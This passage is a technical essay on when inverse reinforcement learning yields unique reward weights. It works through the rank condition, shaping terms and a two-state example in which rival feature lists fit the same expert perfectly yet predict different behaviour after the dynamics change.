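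A flat direction does not hurt imitation in the same environment, but it matters when the aim is to understand what someone wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) mainly have this second use of IRL in mind in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### The rank condition

Suppose that the agent can reach every state. Then the following theorem holds:

The dual loss is strictly convex if and only if rank[Φ, E − γP] = d + |S|.

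The matrix [Φ, E − γP] consists of the d feature columns followed by the |S| columns that span the shaping subspace U. The columns of E − γP are always linearly independent, so the matrix fails to have full column rank exactly when Φξ is a shaping term for some non-zero ξ. This includes the case of linearly dependent features, where Φξ = 0 for some non-zero ξ, because zero is a shaping term. Any non-zero ξ for which Φξ is a shaping term is a flat direction, along which the loss is linear, so the loss is not strictly convex. If there is no such ξ, the Hessian is positive definite at every θ, and the loss is strictly convex.

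A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser. Whether one exists depends on f, as in the example of the demonstrator who never leaves state 2. When the condition fails and a minimiser exists, the minimisers form an affine set whose dimension is d + |S| minus the rank.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) used a slightly weaker condition, which for a problem without safety constraints is rank[Φ, E − γP] = rank Φ + |S|. It makes the reward unique but not necessarily the weights. If an analyst enters the feature "in state 2" twice under two names, the reward and the sum of the two weights are still unique, but the individual weights are not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present the condition as a guarantee of recovering the expert's own reward, but that guarantee requires an extra assumption about the expert.

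An older version of the theorem comes from statistics. An exponential family is a set of probability distributions of the form p(x) ∝ exp(θ · T(x)), where T(x) is a list of statistics. The family is minimal if no non-trivial linear combination of the statistics is constant, and in a minimal family different parameters give different distributions. With one state, the theorem reduces to this result, because the shaping terms are the constants, the soft-optimal policy is proportional to exp(θ · φ(a)), and the rank condition requires that no non-trivial linear combination of the features be constant.

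The parallel extends to runs if the task has a fixed length, no discounting, one starting state and deterministic transitions. The soft-optimal distribution over runs is then an exponential family whose statistics are the feature totals. V(θ) is the logarithm of its normalising constant, also called the log-partition function, and the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* also derives a log-partition function as the dual objective for linear rewards.

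The parallel fails when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the variance of a run's return into a part due to the agent's choices and a part due to the dynamics, and only the first part enters the Hessian. The objective can therefore be flat along a combination of features whose total differs from run to run. For example, the total of the shaping term that earned 0.05 in the lucky run varies with the button's random outcome, but no choice by the agent changes its expected value.

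### Feature sets in the two-state world

In the two-state world, a reward with entries (a, b, c, d) is a shaping term exactly when b = 2a − c and d = 2c − a, so any feature list is easy to check by hand. The feature "landed in state 2" equals 1 when a press ends in state 2.

| Features | Number of features | Rank of [Φ, E − γP] | Rank needed | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In state 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
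| Pressed move | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| In state 1, in state 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| In state 2, landed in state 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| In state 2, pressed move | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| All four (state, button) indicators | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The features "in state 1" and "in state 2" don't give unique weights because, as before, they add up to a constant. Dropping either feature makes the remaining weight unique. For larger worlds, Cao and colleagues worked out when an expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express the condition as a rank. The differences between one chosen action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked into a single matrix, must have rank |S| − 1. In the two-state world the only difference has rows (1, −1) and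 (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required, and adding a constant to the reward is the only change that leaves the objective the same.

The failure of "in state 2" and "landed in state 2" is less obvious, since no nonzero combination of them is constant. It occurs because landing in state 2 now means being in state 2 one step later, when discounting halves the reward. "Landed in state 2" minus twice "in state 2" is (0, 1, −1, −2), the shaping term with η(1) = 0 and η(2) = −2. A fitted model could therefore reward landings, visits or any mixture in the right proportion without changing the policy, so an analyst who includes both features cannot learn from this expert which one matters.

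The features "in state 2" and "pressed move" pass. Together with the two dimensions of U, they span all four dimensions of reward space, so for any policy π that gives both buttons positive probability in each state, log π equals a weighted sum of the two features plus a shaping term. The weights on "in state 2" and "pressed move" are 2.197 and 0 for the usual expert, 0 and 2.197 for an expert who presses "move" nine times in ten in both states, and 2.93 and −0.55 for one who presses it with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/10 in state 2. In every case the fit is perfect and the weights are unique.

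The four indicators can express every reward, so every direction in U is flat again. When only one reward remains, it is because the linear form reduces the dimension of the problem, unless a penalty or the optimiser's starting point picks one. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead credits maximum causal entropy with choosing a single reward, and presents the linear form as a way to reduce the dimension.

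### How many features can have unique weights?

The matrix [Φ, E − γP] has |S||A| rows and d + |S| columns. A matrix cannot have more independent columns than rows, so the rank condition requires

d ≤ |S|(|A| − 1)

If there are more features than independent probabilities in a policy, some weights must be undetermined. In the two-state world, a policy has 2 independent probabilities.

Below the limit, almost every feature list gives unique weights. The feature span and U are both subspaces of the |S||A|-dimensional space of rewards. If their dimensions add up to no more than |S||A|, they generally meet only at the origin, just as a line and a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space do unless the line lies in the plane. If the feature values are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the weights are therefore unique with probability one. Rolland and colleagues similarly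 observe that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify.

The limit on the number of features is very large in realistic problems. The taxi study had 22 features and more than 300,000 road segments. If each segment offered two continuations, the limit would exceed 300,000 features. Twenty-two columns of random digits, with a row for each turn, would almost certainly pass the test just as distances and hard left turns do, and would also yield one weight vector for any driver whose feature expectation lay in the interior of the achievable set. So a unique fitted weight vector is hardly any evidence that the driver cares about the features in the list.

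Hand-picked features can fail the uniqueness condition even when their number is well below the limit, because people often choose categories that cover each state exactly once. The 2023 experiments of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a grid of 36 cells with four actions, which allows up to 108 features. One indicator for each of the 36 cells fails, since the indicators add up to a constant. Using indicators for only the 20 boundary cells passes, even though their version of the condition is stricter and also includes a column for each of two safety constraints.

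Cao and colleagues remark that replacing dependence on the state with dependence on features helps in fitting a model but "does not significantly change the problem considered". This is fair if the problem is to describe every reward that explains a policy, since log π + U is the same set whatever the features. But the replacement greatly changes the number of answers the method returns. In the two-state world, going from four indicators to one feature reduces the minimisers from a plane to a single point, with the same expert and the same data.

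### Unreachable states and episodes that end

The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state. Suppose we add a state 3 to the two-state world. In state 3, "stay" keeps the agent there and "move" takes it to state 1, but no action in states 1 or 2 leads to state 3. The feature "in state 3" is not a shaping term in the enlarged world, so [Φ, E − γP] has full rank, 4. But the agent never starts in state 3 and cannot get there, so the weight on this feature has no effect on the loss. Deleting the rows for unreachable states and counting only reachable states in |S| fixes this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 corollary handles the same problem by adding to U every reward that is zero wherever a soft-optimal agent can go.

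Uniqueness depends on which states the agent can reach, not on which states the expert visited. If the expert never enters a reachable state, the objective still has curvature in the weight on a feature of that state. The more likely problem is that f lies on the boundary of the achievable set, so the weight diverges to infinity.

Constants need care as well. In a discounted task that never ends, a constant reward c is a shaping term with η = c/(1 − γ), and in a task of fixed length it adds the same total to every run. If the agent's actions decide how long an episode lasts, a constant reward per step is an incentive to prolong or shorten it. Consider an agent with two buttons, "continue" and "stop", where "stop" ends the run and γ is 1/2. Each press earns c, and after the end there is nothing more to earn or choose, so the value there is 0. The soft-optimal agent then continues x times as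 often as it stops, where x² = e^c (1 + x). An expert who continues three times in four has x = 3 and c = log(9/4) ≈ 0.81. One who continues half the time has c = −log 2 ≈ −0.69. The weight on the constant is unique and its sign is informative. (At c = 0 the agent continues about 62% of the time, because going on gives it more chances to earn the entropy bonus.)

The shaping potential of the end state has to be 0 here. A constant reward c would therefore have to equal η to match the "stop" button and η/2 to match the "continue" button, which is possible only if c = 0. If an analyst pads finished runs with imaginary steps that also earn c, the same feature becomes a flat direction again. The number of solutions can thus depend on how the software represents the end of an episode.

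### The discount factor and the dynamics

U depends on γ and P, so the same feature list can pass the uniqueness test in one environment and fail it in another. If the agent goes to state 2 with probability p from either state, the curvature of "in state 2" is γ² p(1 − p)/(1 − γ). This is 3/32 at γ = 1/2 and p = 3/4, and it falls to zero as γ does. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the present step, and it cannot change its current state, so its behaviour carries no information about how much it likes being there. The same happens at any γ if the "move" buttons break, so that every press leaves the agent where it is.

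In larger problems, a partial version of this is common. Rolland and colleagues consider exogenous variables, such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market, which the agent's actions do not affect. Let φ be a feature of the weather alone, and let η be its expected discounted sum starting from today's weather. Then φ equals η − γ E[η(tomorrow's weather)], which is a shaping term. We therefore cannot learn from demonstrations how much a farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake, although a feature such as "harvested in the sun" may well have a unique weight, since harvesting is a choice.

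Two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics can remove flat directions. A direction ξ is flat for the sum of their dual losses only if it is flat for each, so Φξ must be a shaping term for both experts. In the two-state world, the only shaping terms shared by γ = 1/2 and γ = 0.9 are the constants, so with one expert at each discount factor, the four indicators have one flat direction instead of two. Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors, or sufficiently different dynamics, can in general determine the reward up to a constant. For linear rewards, Rolland and colleagues stack the two shaping matrices and the features into one matrix. If no combination of features is constant, this matrix must have rank 2|S| + d for the reward to be unique. If some combination is constant, the highest possible rank is 2|S| + d − 1, and at that rank the reward is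 unique up to a constant. With exogenous variables, no number of experts can determine an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant.

Analysts usually have to estimate P, and Rolland and colleagues warn that a rank computed from estimated transitions can mislead, because tiny errors change it. For example, a single feature with entries (0, −1, 1, 2) is a shaping term in the two-state world, so every weight gives the same loss. If a logging error leads the analyst to believe that "move" in state 1 fails once in a hundred presses, the feature misses being a shaping term in the analyst's model by 0.01 in one entry, which is enough for the matrix to have full rank. The curvature at zero weight is then about 0.00002, compared with 0.125 for "in state 2" in the true world. Fitting the expert's action probabilities in this model gives a unique weight of roughly −100, which is entirely due to the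 logging error.

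## Can two feature sets fit the same demonstrations perfectly and give different unique rewards?

They can, as the two-state world shows. Suppose two analysts study the usual expert, who heads for state 2 with probability 3/4 from either state. Analyst A thinks the expert cares about where it is and uses the feature "in state 2". Analyst B thinks the expert cares about which action it takes and uses a feature that equals 1 for "move" in state 1, −1 for "move" in state 2, and 0 for "stay" in either state. Neither feature is a shaping term, so both satisfy the rank condition and each analyst can find at most one best weight.

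The expert's feature expectation under A's feature is 3/4, as before. For B, the expert's discounted count of "move" presses is 15/16 in state 1 and 3/16 in state 2, a difference of 3/4 as well.

To find B's loss, let w be B's weight and write out the soft-optimal equations:

exp V(1) = exp(½V(1)) + exp(w + ½V(2))

exp V(2) = exp(½V(2)) + exp(−w + ½V(1))

Multiplying the second equation by exp(w) makes its right-hand side equal to that of the first, so V(2) = V(1) − w. Substituting this into the first equation gives V(1) = 2 log(1 + e^(w/2)), and B's dual loss is

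2 log(1 + e^(w/2)) − 0.75w

This is exactly A's loss. Both analysts therefore find the weight 2 log 3 ≈ 2.197, and both reproduce the expert's action probabilities exactly. The curvature at the minimum is also the same, so with 100 long runs both would report a standard error of about 0.27. Their rewards, however, are very different:

| State and button | A's reward | B's reward | A's minus B's |
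|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, move | 0 | 2.197 | −2.197 |
| 2, stay | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |
| 2, move | 2.197 | −2.197 | 4.394 |

The last column is the shaping term with η(1) = 0 and η(2) = 4 log 3.

### Why more data would not help

The two features have the same discounted total in every run that starts in state 1, not just on average. Suppose the agent arrives in state 2 at time 3 and is back in state 1 at time 5. A's feature totals 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16 over the visit. B's feature gives 1/4 for the press at time 2 that took the agent there and −1/16 for the press at time 4 that took it back, which also totals 3/16. The same holds for every visit. Because the two fitted policies are identical, no recording from this world, including held-out runs, can favour one analyst over the other.

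The discount factor of 1/2 makes the two weights equal, but the example does not depend on it. At any other discount factor, the two totals would be proportional, and both analysts would still fit perfectly, but with different weights.

The entropy principle does not favor one analyst's reward over the other's either. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) uses maximum causal entropy to resolve the ambiguity between rewards, but both of our analysts have already applied that principle. Since their features have the same expectation under every policy, they solved the same constrained problem and got the same policy. They also got the same multiplier, 2.197, from the feature-matching constraint. To get a reward, each analyst multiplies 2.197 by their own column of feature values, which the demonstrations did not supply.

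The two analysts also disagree about which state is the better place to be. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved that potential shaping shifts the soft value of each state by the potential. Here the shift is 0 in state 1 and 4.394 in state 2:

| Soft value of | According to A | According to B |
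|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| State 2 | 4.97 | 0.58 |

If the agent could choose its starting state, it would be expected to choose state 2 under A and state 1 under B. Under A, the agent goes to state 2 for the rewards it will collect there, while under B it goes for the reward from the press itself. Cao and colleagues describe the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning as disentangling immediate rewards from future ones.

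*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity with an agent that moves from one location to another and may either like the destination or dislike the origin. If the world never ends, this ambiguity is harmless, because a reward of −2.197 for being in state 1 differs from A's reward only by a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour under any dynamics. A third possibility, that the agent likes the move itself, is harmful.

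### The world with swapped buttons

Now suppose we rewire the buttons so that in both states "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. The agent knows about the change, and its reward for each pair of state and button is the same as before. We ask each analyst how often the agent will be in state 2.

A's reward doesn't depend on the buttons, and the agent can still reach either state from either state. Under A, it therefore still goes to state 2 with probability 3/4, but presses different buttons to get there.

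B has to solve the soft-optimal equations again. Let x = exp(½V(1)) and y = exp(½V(2)), and note that exp(2 log 3) = 9. In state 1, "stay" now leads to state 2 and pays nothing, while "move" keeps the agent in state 1 and pays 2 log 3. In state 2, "stay" leads to state 1 and "move" keeps the agent there at a cost of 2 log 3. The equations become

x² = y + 9x

y² = x + y/9

The first gives y = x(x − 9). Substituting this into the second and dividing by x gives x(x − 9)² = x/9, so (x − 9)² = 1/9. Since y is positive, x must be greater than 9, so x = 28/3 and y = 28/9. The agent moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability y/x² = 1/28 and stays in state 2 with probability (y/9)/y² = 1/28. Under B, the agent is therefore in state 2 with probability 1/28 at every step after the first.

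So two perfect fits, each with a unique weight, assign the same event probabilities of 75% and less than 4%. This difference matters when the reward is used to build something. Suppose A is right about the expert, but an engineer in the rewired world trains a machine on B's reward. Under A's reward, counting the entropy bonus, the machine's behaviour is worth 0.39, compared with 2.48 for pressing buttons at random and 2.77 for the best possible behaviour.

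Changes smaller than a full swap also make the two analysts' predictions differ. If the "move" button in state 1 starts to fail one time in ten, A expects the agent to press it 73.6% of the time, and B expects 76.3%. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that the rewards recovered from one environment all predict the same behaviour in every nearby environment, whatever the safety limits, only if each of them equals the expert's reward up to a constant. A's and B's rewards differ by more than a constant, so they cannot both meet this condition.

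A and B also make different predictions if the buttons work normally but the agent's discount factor rises from 1/2 to 0.9. A more patient agent gives more weight to the time it will spend in state 2, so A predicts that it will head there 88% of the time. Under B, the agent gains 2.197 by pressing "move" in state 1 but must lose the same amount before it can gain from that button again. The gain and loss come closer to cancelling as the agent becomes more patient, so B predicts only 55%.

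Analysts A and B make different predictions only when U changes. If someone adds a penalty for pressing "move" in state 1 but leaves the dynamics and the discount factor alone, the two total rewards still differ by the same shaping term, so A and B make the same new prediction.

### Both features in one model

A careful analyst might refuse to choose between A and B, put both features into one model and let the data decide. With weights θ_A and θ_B, the dual loss is

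2 log(1 + e^((θ_A + θ_B)/2)) − 0.75(θ_A + θ_B)

The objective depends only on the sum of the weights, and its minimisers are all the pairs with θ_A + θ_B = 2 log 3. The model has as many features as the two-state world allows, but the difference between its two features is a shaping term, so the rank is 3 and the condition requires 4.

Every point on the line of minimisers reproduces the expert. Here are four of them, with the probability that the agent heads for state 2 in each world:

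| θ_A | θ_B | Original world | Discount factor 0.9 | Swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.296 | −1.099 | 75% | 95% | 96% |
| 2.197 | 0 | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 1.099 | 1.099 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 2.197 | 75% | 55% | 4% |

By the same algebra as before, the odds in favour of state 2 in the swapped world are 3 exp(−2θ_B) along this line. Since θ_B can be any real number, rewards that fit the expert perfectly can give state 2 any probability strictly between 0 and 1 in that world.

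The third row is the reward (0, log 3, log 3, 0), which we earlier read as a reward of log 3 for landing in state 2. That reading depends on the original dynamics. In the swapped world, keeping the four numbers unchanged gives a prediction of 25%, while keeping the reward for landing in state 2 moves the log 3 values to different buttons and gives a prediction of 75%. An analyst who wants to transfer a reward must therefore also decide what the feature means once the dynamics change, and the original demonstrations contain no information about that.

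The line of minimisers crosses the θ_A axis at A's answer and the θ_B axis at B's, because each analyst's model is the joint model with the other analyst's weight set to zero. Neither analyst inferred that zero from the expert's behaviour. Every reward on the line fits the demonstrations, but each analyst's feature span contains only one of them, so each analyst finds a unique answer.

### A feature span as a rule for choosing a reward

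If a feature span shares only the zero reward with U, the set of shaping terms, it contains at most one reward from each equivalence class. Two rewards are behaviourally equivalent in a given world if they differ by a shaping term, so the rewards that fit an expert π form the class log π + U. If the span contains any of these rewards, the solutions of the linear model are exactly the ones it contains, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state as a corollary. Suppose the span contains two rewards from the same class. Their difference lies in U because they are equivalent, and in the span because a span is closed under subtraction. The difference must therefore be zero, so the two rewards are the same.

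A feature span that passes the rank condition therefore works like a rule for choosing one representative from a class of rewards. For example, the fractions 1/2, 2/4 and 50/100 are equal, but the rule "use lowest terms" selects 1/2 and the rule "use a denominator of 100" selects 50/100. Each rule gives a unique answer, but that uniqueness comes from the rule rather than the quantity. The choice is harmless for fractions because they are equal, whereas rewards in the same class are interchangeable only while the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

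Each value function corresponds to exactly one fitting reward, so the rule in effect determines the value function. A's feature forces the values 2.77 and 4.97, and B's forces 2.77 and 0.58, so each analyst implicitly chose a value function by choosing features.

Almost any reward in a class can be the unique answer for some feature list. For example, the reward (0, −log 3, log 27, log 81) also fits the two-state expert. Used as a single feature, it passes the rank condition and gets a fitted weight of 1. The same construction works for every fitting reward that is not a shaping term, and shaping terms fit only an agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random.

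Rival feature lists can be made without building a feature out of the desired answer, which is obviously a cheat. Adding a shaping term to each feature in any list that passes the rank condition gives another list that passes, and the terms can differ between features. When the feature expectations come from a policy in the model, both lists have the same dual loss as a function of θ, so the minimising weights are identical, although they multiply different features. For example, B's feature is A's feature plus the shaping term with η(1) = 0 and η(2) = −2. With d features and |S| states, this construction has d × |S| free numbers. For a problem the size of the taxi study, with 22 features and over 300,000 road segments, that is more than 6.6 million.

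The disagreement can persist with a larger span. A's single feature can fit only experts who head for state 2 with the same probability from both states, but the same disagreement occurs between two more flexible lists of features. The first list contains "in state 2" and "pressed move", and the second contains "pressed move in state 1" and "pressed move in state 2". Each list can fit every policy that gives both buttons positive probability, and its weights are always unique. For the usual expert, the first list gives weights of 2.197 and 0, which is A's reward, and the second gives 2.197 and −2.197, which is B's.

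Working with the classes themselves avoids the need to choose a representative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) did this in one of their proofs, where they needed a one-to-one match between rewards and soft-optimal policies and so treated all the rewards in r + U as a single object. This is enough for comparing estimation methods in a fixed environment, but not for predicting what happens after the buttons are swapped, because rewards in the same class lead to different predictions.

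### Are the features knowledge?

An obvious objection is that analysts do not choose features at random. Someone who studies taxi drivers has good reason to think that the drivers care about distance and hard turns, and that they do not enjoy pressing the accelerator for its own sake. On this view, B's feature is contrived, and leaving it out is common sense. All inference needs assumptions, and restricting the features to sensible ones is one of the better assumptions. Rolland and colleagues suggest this restriction as a possible response to their negative result on exogenous variables.

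A 2023 gridworld experiment by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also supports the objection. They gave an expert a reward of 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and limited how often it could enter certain areas. They then fitted rewards to the expert's exact visit frequencies, once with indicators for the 20 boundary cells and once with indicators for all 36 cells. Both fits were nearly perfect while the limits were in force. When they lifted the limits, the behaviour predicted from the 20 indicators differed from the expert's by about 0.0000001 in total visit frequency, compared with 0.02 for all 36. Both fits used the same demonstrations, so the improvement came from knowing that the reward lay in the smaller span, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour knew because they had designed the expert.

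I think the objection is right that features often carry knowledge, but that knowledge is then a premise of the conclusion, and the analyst should state it as one. A's result is that if the agent cares only about which state it is in, it values each step in state 2 at 2.197 more than a step in state 1. B's result is that if the agent's reward is proportional to B's feature, pressing "move" in state 1 is worth 2.197 to it. Both conditional statements are true and compatible. The analysts contradict each other only if they drop the conditions.

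Since A and B fit equally well at every sample size, neither a good fit nor a small standard error is evidence for either premise. Support has to come from somewhere else, such as an interview with the agent, its behaviour under different wiring, or what we know about similar agents. The premise is also stronger than it sounds, because it requires that drivers care about 22 properties of a road and nothing else.

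Shehab and colleagues give a good example of keeping the evidence from the expert's policy separate from assumptions about rewards. They note that researchers have no generally agreed way to choose one reward from the set that explains a policy. Their own method is an optimisation problem whose constraint admits only rewards that reproduce the expert's policy, and whose objective expresses what the analyst believes about rewards in general. In one version, the reward may change from one time step to the next, and the objective favours the sequence of rewards that needs the fewest features. A reader who doubts that belief can replace the objective and keep the constraint.

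They tested this version on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent's true reward was a combination of two features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell. After learning the reward in an open grid, they computed its soft-optimal policy in a grid with sticky cells, which hold the agent in place with probability 0.8. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it gave to behaviour generated from the true reward, so higher is better. The learned reward's policy scored −1.244, close to the −1.222 of the true reward's policy, while the expert's old policy, carried over unchanged, scored −1.302. The assumption that the reward depends on only a few features was true by construction here, and it helped. The method still did not determine the features, because infinitely many pairs of features span the same set of rewards, so Shehab and colleagues had to align the recovered features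 with the true ones before comparing them.

The objection has much less force when nobody chose the features for their meaning, as with pretrained representations, which are numbers computed by a neural network trained on some other task. The uniqueness theorems still apply, but adding a shaping term to each of 500 network outputs would give another 500 features with the same fit and the same weights. The unique reward therefore depends on assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the original outputs, and an analyst usually has no particular reason to believe that.

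## When is the unique answer the expert's own reward?

A feature list that passes the rank condition gives at most one weight vector. Those weights describe the expert's actual reward only if the feature span contains that reward. The span may instead contain only a shaped copy of it, which leads to the same behaviour in the recorded world but different behaviour elsewhere. It may also contain no reward that leads to the expert's behaviour, and the method will usually return a unique answer even then.

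### The span contains the expert's reward

In 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a recovery theorem for realizable experts, meaning those whose behaviour is soft-optimal for some reward r₀ in the feature span. If the rank condition also holds, r₀ is the only reward the method can return.

The proof uses the earlier argument that a span satisfying the rank condition contains at most one reward from each equivalence class. Both r₀ and any reward the method returns fit the expert, so they belong to the same class and are equal.

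Suppose the two-state expert gets a reward of 2.197 for every step it spends in state 2 and nothing else. Analyst A, whose single feature is "in state 2", recovers this reward exactly. If the expert also got 1 for every step in either state, the span of A's feature would no longer contain the expert's reward. A would still find a weight of 2.197, and the missing constant would not change any prediction because the process never ends. So it is enough for the span to contain the expert's reward up to an added constant.

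The theorem also covers experts who face safety limits, which cap how often the agent may visit certain states or take certain actions. While a limit binds, some changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the example of an agent with one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. Without a limit, it would choose the second action 88% of the time, but a limit holds it to 75%. Any reward that favours the second action by at least log 3 ≈ 1.10 leads to the same 75%. An analyst who did not know about the limit would infer an advantage of exactly log 3, and would wrongly predict 75% without it. To rule out this ambiguity, they require that no non-zero reward in the feature span equal a shaping term plus a combination of the limits' cost functions.

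Realizability requires only that some reward in the class explain the expert's behaviour. The usual expert is realizable for both analyst A and analyst B, so the theorem gives each of them a different r₀. In each case, r₀ is the only reward in the class that explains the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their result as exact identification of the expert's reward, but r₀ is the reward the expert actually pursues only if the class contains that reward.

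### Transfer requires the reward up to a constant

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that inverse reinforcement learning generalises to a set of environments if all the rewards it could return for the original environment predict the same behaviour in each environment of the set. The set in their transfer theorem contains every environment whose transition law is within some distance of the original one, with every choice of safety limits. However small that distance is, inverse reinforcement learning generalises to the set if and only if every reward it could return equals r₀ up to a constant.

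One direction is easy, since adding a constant never changes behaviour in an infinite-horizon discounted task. The proof of the other direction first loosens the limits until none of them binds. Two rewards then predict the same behaviour under a given transition law exactly when they differ by a shaping term for that law. A reward that predicts the same behaviour as r₀ under every nearby law must therefore differ from r₀ by a single term that is a shaping term for all of those laws. The last step is to show that only constants qualify.

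To do this, they construct two laws that have only the constants in common. Under the first, one action keeps the agent in place and another moves it one state along a chain. Under the second, the two actions swap roles. These laws may be very different from the original, so the last step is to mix a small share τ of each with the original law. The two mixtures still have only the constants in common if a certain determinant, which is a polynomial in τ, is nonzero. The polynomial is nonzero at τ = 1, so it has finitely many roots, and τ can be chosen as small as needed while avoiding them.

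In the two-state world, making one button slightly unreliable is enough to rule out every non-constant shaping term common to the original and altered worlds. Suppose "move" in state 1 fails with probability ε > 0. The shaping term's entry for that button changes by ½ε(η(2) − η(1)), and the other three entries stay the same. The two "stay" entries determine η(1) and η(2), so a common shaping term must have the same η in both worlds. The change in the "move" entry must then be zero, so η(1) = η(2) and the shaping term is constant, however small ε is.

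The theorem is about exact agreement, so we cannot use it to find how large the errors are. A's and B's predictions differ by less than three percentage points when the button fails one time in ten, and by 71 percentage points when the buttons swap roles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave the approximate version of the question to future work.

Their definition of generalising also compares the returned rewards with each other and with r₀, which belongs to the class by assumption. If the rank condition holds, the method returns only one reward, so the rewards being compared are all the same. B's model therefore generalises under this definition, even if A is right about the expert and B's prediction for the swapped buttons is badly wrong. The guarantee is useful to someone who knows that the expert's reward is in the class, but it doesn't help them find out whether it is.

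### The gridworld experiment

The gridworld experiment tested these results with an expert that got a reward in only two of the 36 cells. One time in ten, the agent slipped into a random neighbouring cell. It could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangles of cells.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour fitted the reward twice with each feature list (the 20 boundary indicators and the 36 cell indicators), once accounting for the limits and once ignoring them. They then used the fitted rewards to predict behaviour with and without the limits. The table shows the total error in predicted visit frequencies and the shortfall, which is how much worse the predicted behaviour does than the best possible behaviour under the expert's true reward, counting entropy.

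| Features | Limits in the fit | Frequency error, limits in force | Shortfall, limits in force | Frequency error, limits lifted | Shortfall, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 boundary cells | Included | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All 36 cells | Included | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| 20 boundary cells | Ignored | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
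| All 36 cells | Ignored | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The first two rows agree with the theory. The indicators for all 36 cells include those for cells in the limited rectangles. While a limit binds, the reward in those cells can vary over some range without changing what the agent does, but once the limit is gone, that reward affects its behavior. The 20 boundary indicators satisfy the rank condition, so the reward they define can't vary in this way.

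Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that the fit with boundary indicators identified the expert's reward almost perfectly. A weighted sum of boundary indicators is zero in all 16 interior cells, so this would have been impossible if either rewarded cell were in the interior. Both must therefore have been on the boundary, in which case the boundary indicators were bound to do well. The experiment shows how much a correct restriction helps, but it doesn't include a class of 20 features that passes the rank condition and leaves out the true reward.

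The test also changed only the limits, not the dynamics, so it could not detect a shaped copy of the reward. Suppose we add a shaping term to each of the 20 boundary indicators. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, with or without limits, so an exact fit with the new features would predict the same behaviour in every setting in the table. The fit's errors would be as close to zero as those in the first row, although its reward could be very different from the expert's. A test with different slip probabilities, or with two of the direction keys swapped, would have exposed the difference.

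The two fits that ignored the limits illustrate a different problem. An agent that avoids certain cells because of a limit looks just like an agent that dislikes them. The 36 indicators can represent such a dislike for any cell, but the 20 boundary indicators cannot represent it for interior cells. So with the limits in force, the frequency error for the 36 indicators was a tenth of the error for the 20. With the limits lifted, the shortfall was twice as large for the 36 indicators. Their fitted reward treated the effect of the limits as the expert's preference, and this mistake carried over to the new setting.

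### The span contains only a shaped copy

If the fit is perfect but the span of the features does not contain the expert's reward even up to a constant, the method returns the expert's reward plus a shaping term. How much this error matters depends on the shaping term and on how the environment changes.

The same thing can happen with two features that seem less contrived than B's. Suppose the expert gets 2 log 3 ≈ 2.197 for each step in state 2, as A believes, but the "move" button is stiff in state 1, which lowers the reward by log 3 ≈ 1.099 per press, and easy to press in state 2. The expert's reward is then (0, −1.099, 2.197, 2.197), and its soft-optimal policy goes to state 2 with probability 0.60 from state 1 and 0.82 from state 2.

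An analyst suspects that the expert cares about where it is and about the effort of moving, and so uses the features "in state 2" and "pressed move". As before, this list gives unique weights and fits any policy that gives both buttons positive probability, but it can't express a cost that applies to only one of the two "move" buttons. To find the fitted weights, write the expert's reward as a weighted sum of the two features plus a shaping term. The "stay" entry for state 1 forces η(1) = 0, and the other three entries give

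η(2) = 1.099, weight on "in state 2" = 2.197 − ½ × 1.099 = 1.648, weight on "pressed move" = −½ × 1.099 = −0.549

The fit is perfect and the weights are unique, but both weights are wrong. The analyst concludes that the expert mildly dislikes pressing "move" anywhere and values state 2 a quarter less than it really does, because each weight includes half of the cost of the stiff button. Both features correspond to something the expert cares about, and both weights have the right sign.

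If the buttons now swap roles, the two rewards predict the following:

| Probability of being in state 2 next | Under the expert's reward | Under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 91% | 78% |
| From state 2 | 77% | 55% |

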